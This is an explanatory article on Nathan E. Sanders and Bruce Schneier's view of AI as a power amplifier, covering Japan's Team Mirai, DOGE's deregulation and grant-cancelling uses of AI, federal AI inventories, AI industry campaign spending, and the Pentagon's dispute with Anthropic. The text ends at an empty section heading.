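# Nathan E. Sanders on AI and the concentration of power

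## Who Sanders is and what he claims about AI and power

Nathan E. Sanders is an American data scientist who writes about how artificial intelligence (AI) affects democracy. He is an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, and he writes nearly all his essays on the subject with Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School. The two argue that AI's most urgent danger is the concentration of power, meaning a shift of control over decisions, money or institutions from many people to few. They do not think this outcome is inevitable, and much of their work describes cases where citizens, candidates and public agencies use AI to spread power instead.

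### From astrophysics to legislation

Sanders earned a Harvard doctorate in astronomy and astrophysics, then led data science teams at companies such as Legendary Pictures and WarnerMedia, according to his biography at the Berkman Klein Center. He also worked in the Massachusetts legislature as a science policy fellow. During a fellowship at the Kennedy School, he wrote a state bill on the transparency of environmental regulatory data, which is now law, according to the Belfer Center's *A New Future for Democracy*.

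In 2020 and 2021 he helped create the Massachusetts Platform for Legislative Engagement, or MAPLE. According to the research institute Data & Society (2025), MAPLE is meant to make it easy for Massachusetts residents to testify to their state legislature. Sanders explained the need for it in *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, an interview he and Schneier gave to the magazine Big Think. Massachusetts legislators file about 8,000 pieces of legislation a year, and people who want to influence this legislation must work out for themselves which bills matter to them, what the legal language means and which bills might pass. MAPLE uses AI to gather and explain that information.

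Sanders and Schneier published their first essay together in January 2023, a New York Times piece on ChatGPT and lobbying, and have written dozens since. So it is often impossible to tell which of them an idea comes from, though there are some clues. Schneier told Big Think that he came up with treating democracy as an "information system", a premise that matters a good deal to their critics. He also used their four-part account of AI's advantages in *How AI Will Change Democracy* (2024), which he wrote alone. A few of Sanders's pieces have other co-authors, including two from 2025 on AI policy in the US states, written with Alexander Pascal, the Berkman Klein Center's executive director.

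Sanders's longest statement of his own views is a January 2026 radio interview, WRVO's *Nathan Sanders on the Campbell Conversations*. He defines AI broadly as any technology that takes over a cognitive function once exclusive to humans, which includes route planners as well as large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. He calls AI a "fundamentally power magnifying technology" and says that concentrated power is the central risk it poses to democracy. He is particularly troubled that a very small number of companies, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area, are gathering wealth on an unprecedented scale while neither major US party has organized a response. This seems to him "an existential democratic risk". He uses "existential" more loosely than AI safety researchers, who use "existential risk" to mean human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.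 When the host asked for a number between 1 (the end of civilization) and 10 (the best of all possible worlds), Sanders chose 5.

### The amplifier claim

The argument starts from four things that Sanders told Big Think AI adds to the abilities of a person or an organization. AI can make decisions faster (speed), perform more tasks at once (scale) and perform more types of task (scope). It can also weigh far more factors than the five to seven ideas a person can keep in mind, an ability he and Schneier call sophistication. Applying this to US disability benefits, he said that tens of thousands of people die every year while waiting for a payout, and that AI could speed up the decisions for less than it would cost to hire enough staff. But an agency could also build systematic bias into the process and deny benefits just as quickly.

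The phrase "power amplifier" means that AI increases what its controller can do, for good or ill, so the effect depends on who controls the system. Schneier and Sanders think the people best placed to use it now are the owners of a few technology companies and the executives who run governments. *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*, their October 2025 essay, explains why AI could give government executives more power. New leaders struggle to impose their will on a civil service, partly because officials have administrative discretion, the room for judgment that laws and orders leave to the people who carry them out. Changing the instructions of an AI model that does the same work is trivial by comparison. Schneier and Sanders see this danger in DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body that President Trump set up in January 2025.

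Sanders has since put more emphasis on companies. In June 2026, he and Schneier replied to Senator Bernie Sanders' proposal for public ownership of AI company stock in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*. They described the concentration of power, wealth and control in the hands of "tech oligarchs" as "the most urgent risk posed by AI", and wrote that their book had reached the same conclusion. Their October essay had warned more broadly of "elites and authoritarians" and took most of its examples from government.

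Sanders's claim that AI amplifies power also applies to outsiders. In the 2024 US elections, challengers to sitting members of Congress used AI to make personalized calls to voters and to produce podcasts in the candidate's own voice. Sometimes both sides gain, and the net effect is hard to judge. Sanders gave WRVO the example of Brazil, which spends about 1% of its GDP on running its courts and roughly another 1% on penalties in cases the government loses. Brazilian courts adopted AI for administrative work and began to shrink a backlog that had grown for years. Litigants then used AI to write and file cases, and new cases now arrive even faster. Sanders thinks a legal system of machines communicating with machines would be disastrous. But many of these cases are suits by citizens against the state, and he thinks democracy gains if more people can bring them and get an answer.

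### Team Mirai

Sanders and Schneier have followed the Japanese party Team Mirai ("the Future Party") more closely than any other example. Its founder, the software engineer Takahiro Anno, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 at 33, without party backing or an advertising budget. Schneier and Sanders (2026) describe in *Rewiring Democracy Now* how an AI avatar he had trained on his manifesto answered 8,600 voters' questions during a seventeen-day livestream. Anno finished fifth of 56 candidates, with more than 150,000 votes.

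Since then his team has built tools that collect voters' views as well as answer their questions. An AI interviewer asks a voter open questions about a policy and follows up on the replies, and the party publishes each session anonymously. By December 2025 the interviewer had conducted more than 8,200 interviews. Almost a third of the interview time went to a bill that would shrink the Diet, Japan's legislature, and AI condensed more than 36,000 messages on that bill into thirteen findings. A separate chatbot, Idobata, turns a conversation into a proposed amendment to the party's manifesto. Anno accepts or rejects the amendment, and the person who suggested it can see his decision.

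This process gives voters a hearing and a visible answer, which is more than most parties offer, but no control over the platform. The manifesto's first full version drew about 9,700 suggestions, 98% of them through the Idobata chatbot, and the party accepted 348. It accepted 190 of the chatbot's suggestions, or about 2%, compared with about 80% of the roughly 200 that people filed directly on GitHub, a site where programmers propose changes to shared files. Some of the difference may come from small technical corrections, which made up part of the accepted changes in 2024. Anno concedes that the people who use the tools may not be typical and that the AI may distort what they tell it, so he treats the results as a range of views rather than as votes, and he makes the final decision himself.

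Anno won a seat in the upper house in July 2025. In the lower-house election of February 2026, Team Mirai won 11 seats with 3.97 million votes, 6.9% of the total, Asia Times reported. Its public funding rose from roughly $1 million to about $5 million, and Anno told Sanders and Schneier, for *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (2026), that he thought the party could triple its seats at the next elections. By July 2026 the party was more cautious. It now plans to limit its candidates in next spring's local elections and to build a record partly through joint bills with other parties, according to Adnkronos' *Team Mirai Faces Challenge of How to Confront Takaichi Govt* (2026).

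Team Mirai has had little influence on government so far. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) holds over two-thirds of the lower house and has little incentive to make concessions, as Anno acknowledged in Jiji Press' *Team Mirai to Mull Joining Govt if Requested* (2026). The LDP has also agreed to start using two of Team Mirai's free tools, one that explains bills and one that tracks political money. Anno wants this because he sees Team Mirai as a utility for the whole political system. Sharing the tools also means that they amplify the power of the country's strongest party as well as the newcomer's.

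### The book and its four responses

In October 2025 MIT Press published Schneier and Sanders's *Rewiring Democracy*, which surveys uses of AI in campaigns, legislatures, agencies, courts and civic groups. In the book, they ask four things of citizens and policymakers in democracies.

They should reform the way companies develop AI, with more transparency, limits on the exploitative use of data, and public oversight. The authors also want public AI, meaning models that public institutions build and run under democratic control, to compete with corporate models. Citizens should resist harmful uses, such as facial recognition that automates surveillance. Governments should use AI responsibly where it helps people, for instance to translate or to speed up routine decisions. Sanders wants the law to set shorter deadlines for benefit decisions and let agencies meet them with AI or more staff.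 Finally, democracies should renovate the institutions that AI puts under strain, such as political advertising rules that were written without deepfakes in mind. Sanders told WRVO that this work includes campaign finance reform, although that issue has nothing inherently to do with technology.

Reviewers have liked the book's survey better than its remedies. *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* (2025) calls the book important and encyclopedic but objects that the part on making AI safe for democracy is the shortest. It criticizes the book's principles for democratic AI for calling for systems to be "actively debiased" and "reasonably secure" without defining either term. It also criticizes the book for listing products without checking how well they perform. Robert Diab, whose 2026 review shares the book's title, finds the recommendations sensible but doubts the premise that democracy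 is an information system for turning individual preferences into group decisions. He argues that democratic institutions also give people a place to disagree productively and to meet as political equals, and that slow public debate is often a sign of health.

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks makes that point much more forcefully in *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, a review published in *Nature* on November 18, 2025. She welcomes the book as a middle path between hype and panic, but says that it shrinks and distorts political problems "to fit a single solution", AI. She writes that people form their preferences while governing themselves, so a system that only collects and processes preferences leaves out most of that work. She notes that the book's list of democracy's purposes omits preventing tyranny and protecting minority rights, and she objects to its suggestion that AI proxies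 could vote on people's behalf without consulting them.

The "single solution" charge is too strong as a description of the remedies. Campaign finance reform is not an AI product, and Schneier told Big Think that AI cannot fix the chronic underfunding of the US tax agency, because Congress chose to underfund it. *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an extract from the book published in AI Frontiers, warns that voting proxies work only if people do not let them erode their democratic instincts. But Eubanks is right about the premise, as Team Mirai shows. Its interviewer draws considered opinions from thousands of people, but each of them is talking to a machine and does not have to persuade the others. Her remark about tyranny is also awkward for two writers whose chief fear is concentrated power.

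### Is an amplifier neutral?

As an amplifier, AI may favor those who already have more. If AI doubles what every campaign can do with a dollar, a campaign with ten times its rival's money still has ten times the reach, and the absolute gap between them doubles. The poorer side gains ground only if it previously had too little to reach voters at all, as Anno did in 2024. The book concedes much of this, saying that AI makes everyone's resources go further and that "this especially benefits those with the most resources".

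Other critics argue that AI itself, or the industry that makes it, favors the concentration of power. In *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, the sociologist Gina Neff (2025) argues that AI inherently tends toward centralization. Diab points out that Sanders's book expects technology to spread from the bottom up, while a few firms control the most powerful systems. Team Mirai depends on one of these firms, since its small team builds its software with heavy use of Claude Code, a coding assistant from Anthropic.

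Sanders and Schneier reply in *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (2025) by quoting the historian Melvin Kranzberg, who said that technology "is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral". On this view, AI does push society in particular directions, but people chose those directions and can choose others. The two also say that people often ask them to speak for AI optimists, though they spend most of their time on the need to reform the industry. *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) develops the argument with the example of a medical practice, whose managers could respond to AI by giving one doctor five times the patients and firing the other four. Whether they do depends on market incentives, which a society can change separately from the technology. Sanders and Schneier also attribute the high cost of leading models partly to a business decision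 to keep chasing small advances at enormous expense. On his own in *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good* (2026), Schneier goes further, writing that AI's effect on human agency depends "mostly on the economic system" and treating even chatbots' flattery as a commercial design choice.

This answers Neff only in part. It shows that ownership of AI by a few companies is not inevitable, but the best evidence is Apertus, a language model from Swiss public institutions, which Sanders and Schneier admit does not seriously compete with the leading commercial models on performance. They also undercut their own even-handedness in the October 2025 essay, where they write that AI itself poses no inherent threat to citizens, but also that it gives "structural advantages to entrenched power" and that automation by its nature gives more control to those at the top. Taken together, these statements suggest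 that AI amplifies power in favor of those already at the top of a hierarchy, unless laws or public alternatives offset this.

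## How AI could shift power to whoever runs the government

Schneier and Sanders (2025) published *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, their main account of how AI could concentrate power inside government, on February 10, 2025, three weeks after President Trump set up DOGE. The Washington Post had reported that DOGE was running sensitive federal data through AI programs to find spending to cut. An official who had followed DOGE's work told the Post that the ultimate aim was to replace "the human workforce with machines". The article described how such a replacement would affect a president's powers.

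### From many officials to one set of instructions

Schneier and Sanders start their argument from a limit on presidents' power. An executive order often has no real effect until it changes what civil servants do. There are a great many civil servants, and most of them outlast the president who gave the order. Schneier and Sanders compare them to ballast, because their number and continuity make the government hard to turn. Administrative discretion, such as deciding who qualifies for a benefit, is also spread among many of them.

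If AI takes over these decisions, the discretion moves to the model and the instructions it follows. A leader could then redirect an automated welfare program to favor one group "with a single prompt change", meaning a change to the model's written instructions. Immigration agencies could switch targets in the same way, and regulators could increase or reduce their scrutiny of a particular company. Congress would also lose power, because a president who wanted to get around a statute would no longer need thousands of officials to go along with a strained reading of it.

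The researcher and artist Eryk Salvaggio had made a similar argument a day earlier in *Anatomy of an AI Coup* (2025). He wrote that once an agency has dismissed its staff, its leaders can give the agency any purpose by writing it into a chatbot's standing instructions. He added that the AI would only have to seem like a plausible substitute for long enough to push the staff out, even if it did the work badly.

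Suppose a benefits agency has 2,000 caseworkers, who approve half of all disability claims. The law promises payment to anyone unable to do "substantial work". A new director wants to pay fewer people and sends a memo asking for a stricter reading. Some caseworkers follow it, and others keep to past practice. The legal office raises doubts, someone shows the memo to a congressional committee, and after a year the approval rate has fallen to 46%.

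Now suppose a model decides the claims by following a few pages of instructions. The director's office adds one sentence telling the model to treat any paid work in the past two years as proof that the applicant can work. By the next morning the new test applies to every claim, and approvals drop to 35%. Congress has not changed the statute, and no caseworker had to agree. Each rejected applicant gets a separate refusal that doesn't show that thousands of others lost for the same reason. The next director could delete the sentence just as quickly, which is why Schneier and Sanders think AI would raise the stakes of every transfer of power.

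The company that supplies the model could also change the outcome. An update might change how the model weighs medical notes and reduce approvals, even if nobody at the agency had changed the instructions. Schneier and Sanders point out that a few secretive companies decide how the most widely used models work and could change a model's biases, in general or for one government use, without outsiders noticing. These companies have business reasons to please political leaders, who can also coerce them.

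### DOGE's record

Musk had left DOGE by September 2025. In *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI In Government*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) wrote that DOGE had saved little money and had automated few tasks successfully. They blamed the aims of the people in charge and thought another administration could use the same technology well, for instance to help immigration judges with routine work.

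Later audits support them on the savings. DOGE's website claims $110 billion in savings from terminated contracts, grants and leases. *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that some of these figures were wrong or lacked evidence. For example, DOGE had counted $1.7 billion for a military health contract that was never ended or reduced.

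DOGE effectively shut down in late 2025, Williams reported in *DOGE's official July 4 expiration date leaves a lasting legacy* (2026). GAO's *DOGE* (2026) identified 206 DOGE staff in the Executive Office of the President, at least 128 of whom had left their posts there by the end of January 2026. DOGE's temporary organization formally ended on July 4, 2026. The permanent office around it, the U.S. DOGE Service, still exists and could continue some of the same work, GAO noted. An official at the office told the news site FedScoop in April 2026 that it was adding staff.

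DOGE's most ambitious AI project was a tool for cutting regulations. Sanders and Schneier said DOGE intended to use it to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. The deadline was January 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's return to office, according to The Express Tribune's *DOGE deploys AI to target thousands of federal regulations*. The advocacy group Democracy Forward later obtained DOGE's slides and instructions for one user, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). These documents, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), explain the procedure.

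The AI compared each section of a regulation with the underlying statute and recommended keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it. Staff then agreed or disagreed in a spreadsheet, and the software drafted the legal documents for the repeal. DOGE told staff that they made all the decisions and that elimination was "the default case". Officials were supposed to write three or four sentences to justify keeping a section against the tool's advice, but only one to justify deleting a section against its advice.

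According to one slide, more than 8,000 words of prompts would enforce a presidential order on deregulation. The AI was to look for nine kinds of fault, including costs to private parties that "appear to outweigh public benefits". Officials can reasonably disagree about whether costs outweigh benefits, but DOGE wrote a single set of criteria for all of them. This is close to what the Atlantic essay predicted, although HUD's staff kept their jobs and their right to object.

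The tool may not have removed any rules. According to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD*, a person familiar with the documents said that neither the documents nor the Federal Register, the government's official journal, shows whether HUD acted on the tool's advice. Across the whole government, the administration reported 646 deregulatory actions up to the end of October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Actions to Slash Red Tape Fall Short of Early Promises* (2026) found at least 17 deregulatory actions by mid-March 2026 that officials expected to affect the economy by $100 million or more. One action can repeal several rules, but these totals are still far from half of 200,000 rules. Faster drafting does not remove the legal review, public comment and lawsuits that usually come with a repeal.

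### The humanities grants

DOGE came closer to the feared scenario at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholarship. In early April 2025, DOGE canceled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million in total. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) reconstructs how this happened. She describes two DOGE staff members in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who had no experience in government or in awarding grants.

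The agency's staff had already rated grants for any connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. For each grant they had marked as unconnected, Fox gave ChatGPT the short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and an explanation of under 120 characters. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city governments and for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses.

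Cavanaugh's testimony supports the idea of civil servants as ballast. He said DOGE worked fast "to avoid Government employees dragging their feet on cancellations". The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. He asked DOGE to spare the grants that had no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused, and DOGE sent the termination letters under McDonald's name. OpenAI, the supplier, also influenced the cuts by accident. Fox never defined DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it, so OpenAI's training determined the meaning of a term that helped decide who lost public money.

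But AI mattered less here than it might seem. DOGE spared only about 40 Biden-era grants, and Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that Fox and Cavanaugh made clear they were also targeting grants that simply did not fit the new administration's priorities. ChatGPT therefore did little of the selecting. It mostly supplied reasons, which fits Salvaggio's description of AI as "a technology for manufacturing excuses" better than it fits the picture of an automated bureaucracy. Two people could have read the 1,400 short descriptions in a few days, and Fox had already searched them for words such as "gay" and "tribal". He and Cavanaugh could overrule the head of an agency because they came from DOGE, and they could have done so without ChatGPT.

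On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. Government lawyers had argued that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", as Collins reported in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (2026). The NEH has begun to restore the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

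Using AI also left unusually good evidence, since a judge can read a prompt but would find little trace of a hundred officials' private judgments. But the government at first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. It produced about 3,700 more only after McMahon ordered it to complete the record.

### The federal inventory

Sanders and Schneier have since turned to the government's routine use of AI. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that on April 14, 2026, the White House budget office listed 3,611 active or planned uses across federal agencies, 70% more than in the Biden administration's last list. Sanders and Schneier call this a transfer of decisions from humans to machines "on a massive scale".

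They pick out four cases. An office of the health department hired the data analysis company Palantir to flag grant applications that do not match the administration's ideology. The Bureau of Prisons is developing a system to predict which new inmates will misbehave, which could send people to high-security confinement before they have done anything wrong in custody. The veterans' department is building an AI that would listen to calls to its crisis line and estimate each caller's risk of suicide. The energy department is testing AI control of nuclear reactors and aims to have the AI respond to safety incidents on its own.

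Sanders and Schneier concede that the government could run any of these programs responsibly. Prisons have used statistics to classify inmates for decades. Automatic control of reactors is well studied, and the AI project began under Biden. Many people in both parties want to help veterans at risk. On the grant scanner, they write that the real objection is to the policy, since agencies are supposed to comply with executive orders.

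That last concession weakens their argument, because an AI that applies a president's ideology to every application is very close to what they warned about in 2025, when they objected to how easy such control would be as well as to its use. The concession also leaves out the law. McMahon had ruled a month earlier that a new administration may pursue lawful funding priorities but "has no license to suppress disfavored ideas". Her case concerned grants that the agency had already awarded, so it does not settle whether the health department's scanner is legal, but an executive order alone would not make it legal.

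The count cannot show whether decisions have moved from people to machines. It includes planned systems as well as working ones, and 70 of the entries are for translation, which can help an official without deciding anything. Most descriptions are one sentence long, but to tell who decides, a reader would need to know who writes the instructions, who can change them, and how often staff reject what the system recommends. The inventory can also miss important uses. FedScoop found that HUD's list leaves out the deregulation tool, and a staff member who uses a chatbot, like Fox, may not think of his work as a system he should report.

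### Who should be able to slow a president down?

Presidents are supposed to direct agencies, and voters elect them partly to change what the government does, but unelected officials can slow them down. Schneier and Sanders partly accept this argument, writing that AI could in theory let new leaders carry out their voters' wishes swiftly. For example, a president elected to shorten the wait for disability benefits would reasonably want a civil service that responds overnight.

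Their argument is stronger about law than about speed. Congress gave decisions on humanities grants to the NEH's chair, advised by a council of private citizens, and gave DOGE no part in them. An official who stalls may be thwarting the voters or keeping the agency within the law. Replacing him with AI removes both kinds of resistance, unless the model refuses unlawful instructions.

AI could also strengthen the legislature. Schneier and Sanders (2025) report in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* that about 20% of US state legislative staffers were using AI by the end of 2024, and another 40% were considering it. They argue that lawmakers will gain influence if they use AI to develop their own positions and hear from more constituents, but will lose influence if they use it to write down what party leaders want.

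Legislators with better drafting help could also write more detailed statutes, which would leave the executive less to interpret. More detail would have mattered at HUD, where the tool's first test was whether a rule had a clear basis in the statute. But an executive can disregard even a detailed statute, so Congress also needs courts that will enforce what it writes. The NEH's statute already laid out who reviews an application and what happens when a grantee fails to deliver, and DOGE canceled the grants anyway.

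Another objection is that AI may be a worse tool for autocrats than Schneier and Sanders fear. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for calling someone risky, and that every threshold hurts the regime. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government monitors a million people, of whom 100 are organizing against it. A system that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag about 10,000 innocent people, whose treatment may create new opponents. A stricter threshold might cut the false alarms to 1,000 but catch only 50 organizers. They argue that better engineering does not remove this trade-off, because real threats are rare, people change their behavior to avoid detection, and local officials manipulate the figures.

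They see the result in China, where the authorities tighten control, provoke a backlash and then abruptly loosen it. Their main example is the end of the "zero covid" policy in December 2022, after nationwide protests, although local officials rather than predictive models enforced the policy's lockdowns.

This limits AI as a means of finding hidden enemies, but much of what Schneier and Sanders describe requires no such prediction. The director of the hypothetical benefits agency only has to change a rule, and the applicants identify themselves. Errors also don't always do a leader much harm. DOGE canceled the grants despite ChatGPT's absurd answers about plastics and Moses, though those answers helped the grantees a year later, when McMahon used them to show how little reasoning lay behind the decisions.

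### Safeguards

Sanders and Schneier want federal and state agencies to assess the risks of an AI system and invite public comment before they use it for anything sensitive. In their September 2025 essay they also asked for legally binding ethical rules and independent inspectors to enforce them. By their account, a Canadian directive requires agencies to score the risks of automated systems that make administrative decisions about citizens, explain the benefits and risks in detail, and consult certain stakeholders from the start. Sanders and Schneier would add a public comment period and require agencies to answer the comments. They describe France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 as arguably the "gold standard", because it opens the algorithms behind administrative decisions to public records requests, requires agencies to tell people when they have used one, and lets those people appeal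 to a human.

An assessment before launch would not have caught the problem at the invented benefits agency, because the original instructions were harmless and the director added the damaging sentence later. To catch it, the law would have to require notice and comment for significant changes to the instructions, as it does for changes to regulations. Appeals to a human would help individual applicants if the reviewer applied the statute and not the director's sentence, and a run of successful appeals might expose the pattern.

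Access to the instructions themselves would help most, and the French approach comes closest to providing it. In the United States, Democracy Forward got DOGE's slides through a records request, but the pages about the prompts are marked "Exemption 5", which agencies use to withhold internal deliberations.

All of these measures work only if the executive cooperates or someone can compel it to. Sanders and Schneier point out that the Trump administration fired independent inspectors general. DOGE did not answer GAO's questions about its savings. In the humanities case, the grantees had to sue. A preliminary order in 2025 stopped the government from spending their money elsewhere, but the final ruling came thirteen months after the letters, too late for some of the research leave the grants were meant to pay for.

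## How AI companies gain power, and what Sanders would do about it

Companies can gain power from AI without running any part of the government. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) explain how they think this happens. They wrote the essay in July, when much of the American argument about AI concerned data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. They share the protesters' worries about land, energy prices and pollution, but they think the companies can accept losing many of these fights because the companies want something much bigger.

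### Whole industries

US companies are spending about $750 billion on data centers in 2026. The market for business software is roughly twice that size. Schneier and Sanders say AI companies want to capture all the value that entire industries create. They say AI has arguably taken over customer service and consumer sales already. Software development, design, management and legal work could come next, and the companies and their allies imagine AI replacing teachers and doctors. Money that now pays staff and smaller businesses would go to the owners of a few AI companies.

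Schneier and Sanders doubt that local protest can stop a project with enough money behind it. They give the example of Saline, a Michigan township of 3,000 people. By their account, officials there voted against a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued and forced a settlement that let the project go ahead. They say protesters do best against early, speculative proposals that might have come to nothing anyway.

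Protest may work better than they suggest. Opponents blocked or delayed 75 data center projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). In November, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Some of the delayed projects will still go ahead, but the industry can't easily ignore losses on that scale.

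### Election money

AI companies' leaders and investors have put some of their wealth into super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national AI rules that would override state laws. A competing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards.

Schneier and Sanders fairly link the networks to OpenAI and Anthropic, though the links are less direct than that sounds. Sledge reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that Leading the Future got its money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from OpenAI's investors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections.

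On November 25, three weeks after the midterms, Sanders and Schneier published *Democrats Must Unite on AI Regulation* (2026). They wrote that Democrats still had no compelling plan for AI, even though it was a primary force behind the economic disruption and political corruption that had driven many people to vote. They added that AI companies and their boosters had "tossed around hundreds of millions of dollars" in the elections. The available counts are lower. By late September, AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). A tracker cited by Stan puts AI super PACs' spending at $79 million, across 68 House and Senate seats.

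That money bought little. The biggest contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future got rid of an opponent without gaining an obvious ally.

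The networks then mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

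Campaign money can have effects that don't appear in election results, such as when a legislator drops a bill for fear of the next campaign. In *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*, Munis (2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders telling reporters that AI companies "have a gun at our heads" because they can spend huge sums to defeat anyone who favors sensible regulation. Schneier and Nathan Sanders want public financing of campaigns and state rules that could survive *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that allowed corporations to spend freely on elections.

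### The fight over state laws

The companies have done better in the White House. In May 2025, Congress debated Senator Ted Cruz's proposal to ban state regulation of AI for ten years. Seventeen Republican governors objected, and lawmakers voted it down almost unanimously. When the idea came back that autumn, Sanders and Schneier (2025) argued in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* that states were the only effective check on the companies' growing power, because Congress had done almost nothing.

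AI companies say that fifty sets of rules would slow them down and help China. Sanders and Schneier answer that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs cope with local rules, and that AI companies already comply with stricter ones in Europe. The comparison with other industries is weaker than it looks, because federal law sets the main safety standards for cars and drugs. But a ban on state AI laws would not have replaced them with similar federal standards.

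In December 2025 Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold federal funds from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, call this a favor to the industry against the wishes of voters, more than 70% of whom wanted state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy. They overstate the order's effect when they write that it "neutered" the states, because an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Lobbying was also only one cause of the order. Sanders and Schneier themselves mention conservative ideology and rivalry with China, and Vice President JD Vance wanted to keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future.

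Still, one president gave the industry much of what Congress had refused it, and Congress may yet give it more. According to the news site ArcaMax, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, have drafted a bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

AI companies also gain money and influence by selling to the government, but the government can be the more powerful party. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to a $200 million partnership with the Defense Department. The company insisted that the department not use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted those limits removed, and months of negotiation failed.

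On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Within hours, OpenAI agreed to supply AI for classified systems. The administration also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously applied only to foreign companies, and tried to stop military contractors from doing business with it. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which might have let them force changes to the models.

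In *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) saw much of this as ordinary bargaining. The Pentagon buys products that kill people and can reasonably ask for AI that meets its needs, and a company can refuse to sell. They thought only the government's threats were out of place. They admired Amodei's stand but called it "primarily posturing", because the leading models perform about equally well and a reputation for ethics helps set Anthropic apart.

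They concluded that the public could not rely on either side. If people object to using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous warfare, the law should restrict what the military may do. If they object to officials forcing a company to accept unsafe uses, the law should protect suppliers better.

The courts have since disagreed about the designation, which Hegseth made under two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under one of them, calling it "illegal and baseless", as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

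On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Anthropic's models and bar them from Defense Department work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter its models to stop them performing national security tasks. Schneier and Sanders had similarly warned in 2025 that a supplier could change a model without outsiders noticing.

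Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

These rulings strengthen the argument for changing the law, because Anthropic's protection currently depends on which statute the government uses against it. The charge of posturing now looks weaker. Sanders and Schneier thought Anthropic's stance was "quite possibly worth the cost of the lost contracts", but the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Marketing is a poor explanation for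 such an expensive stand, unless Anthropic underestimated the cost.

### Stock, taxes and public AI

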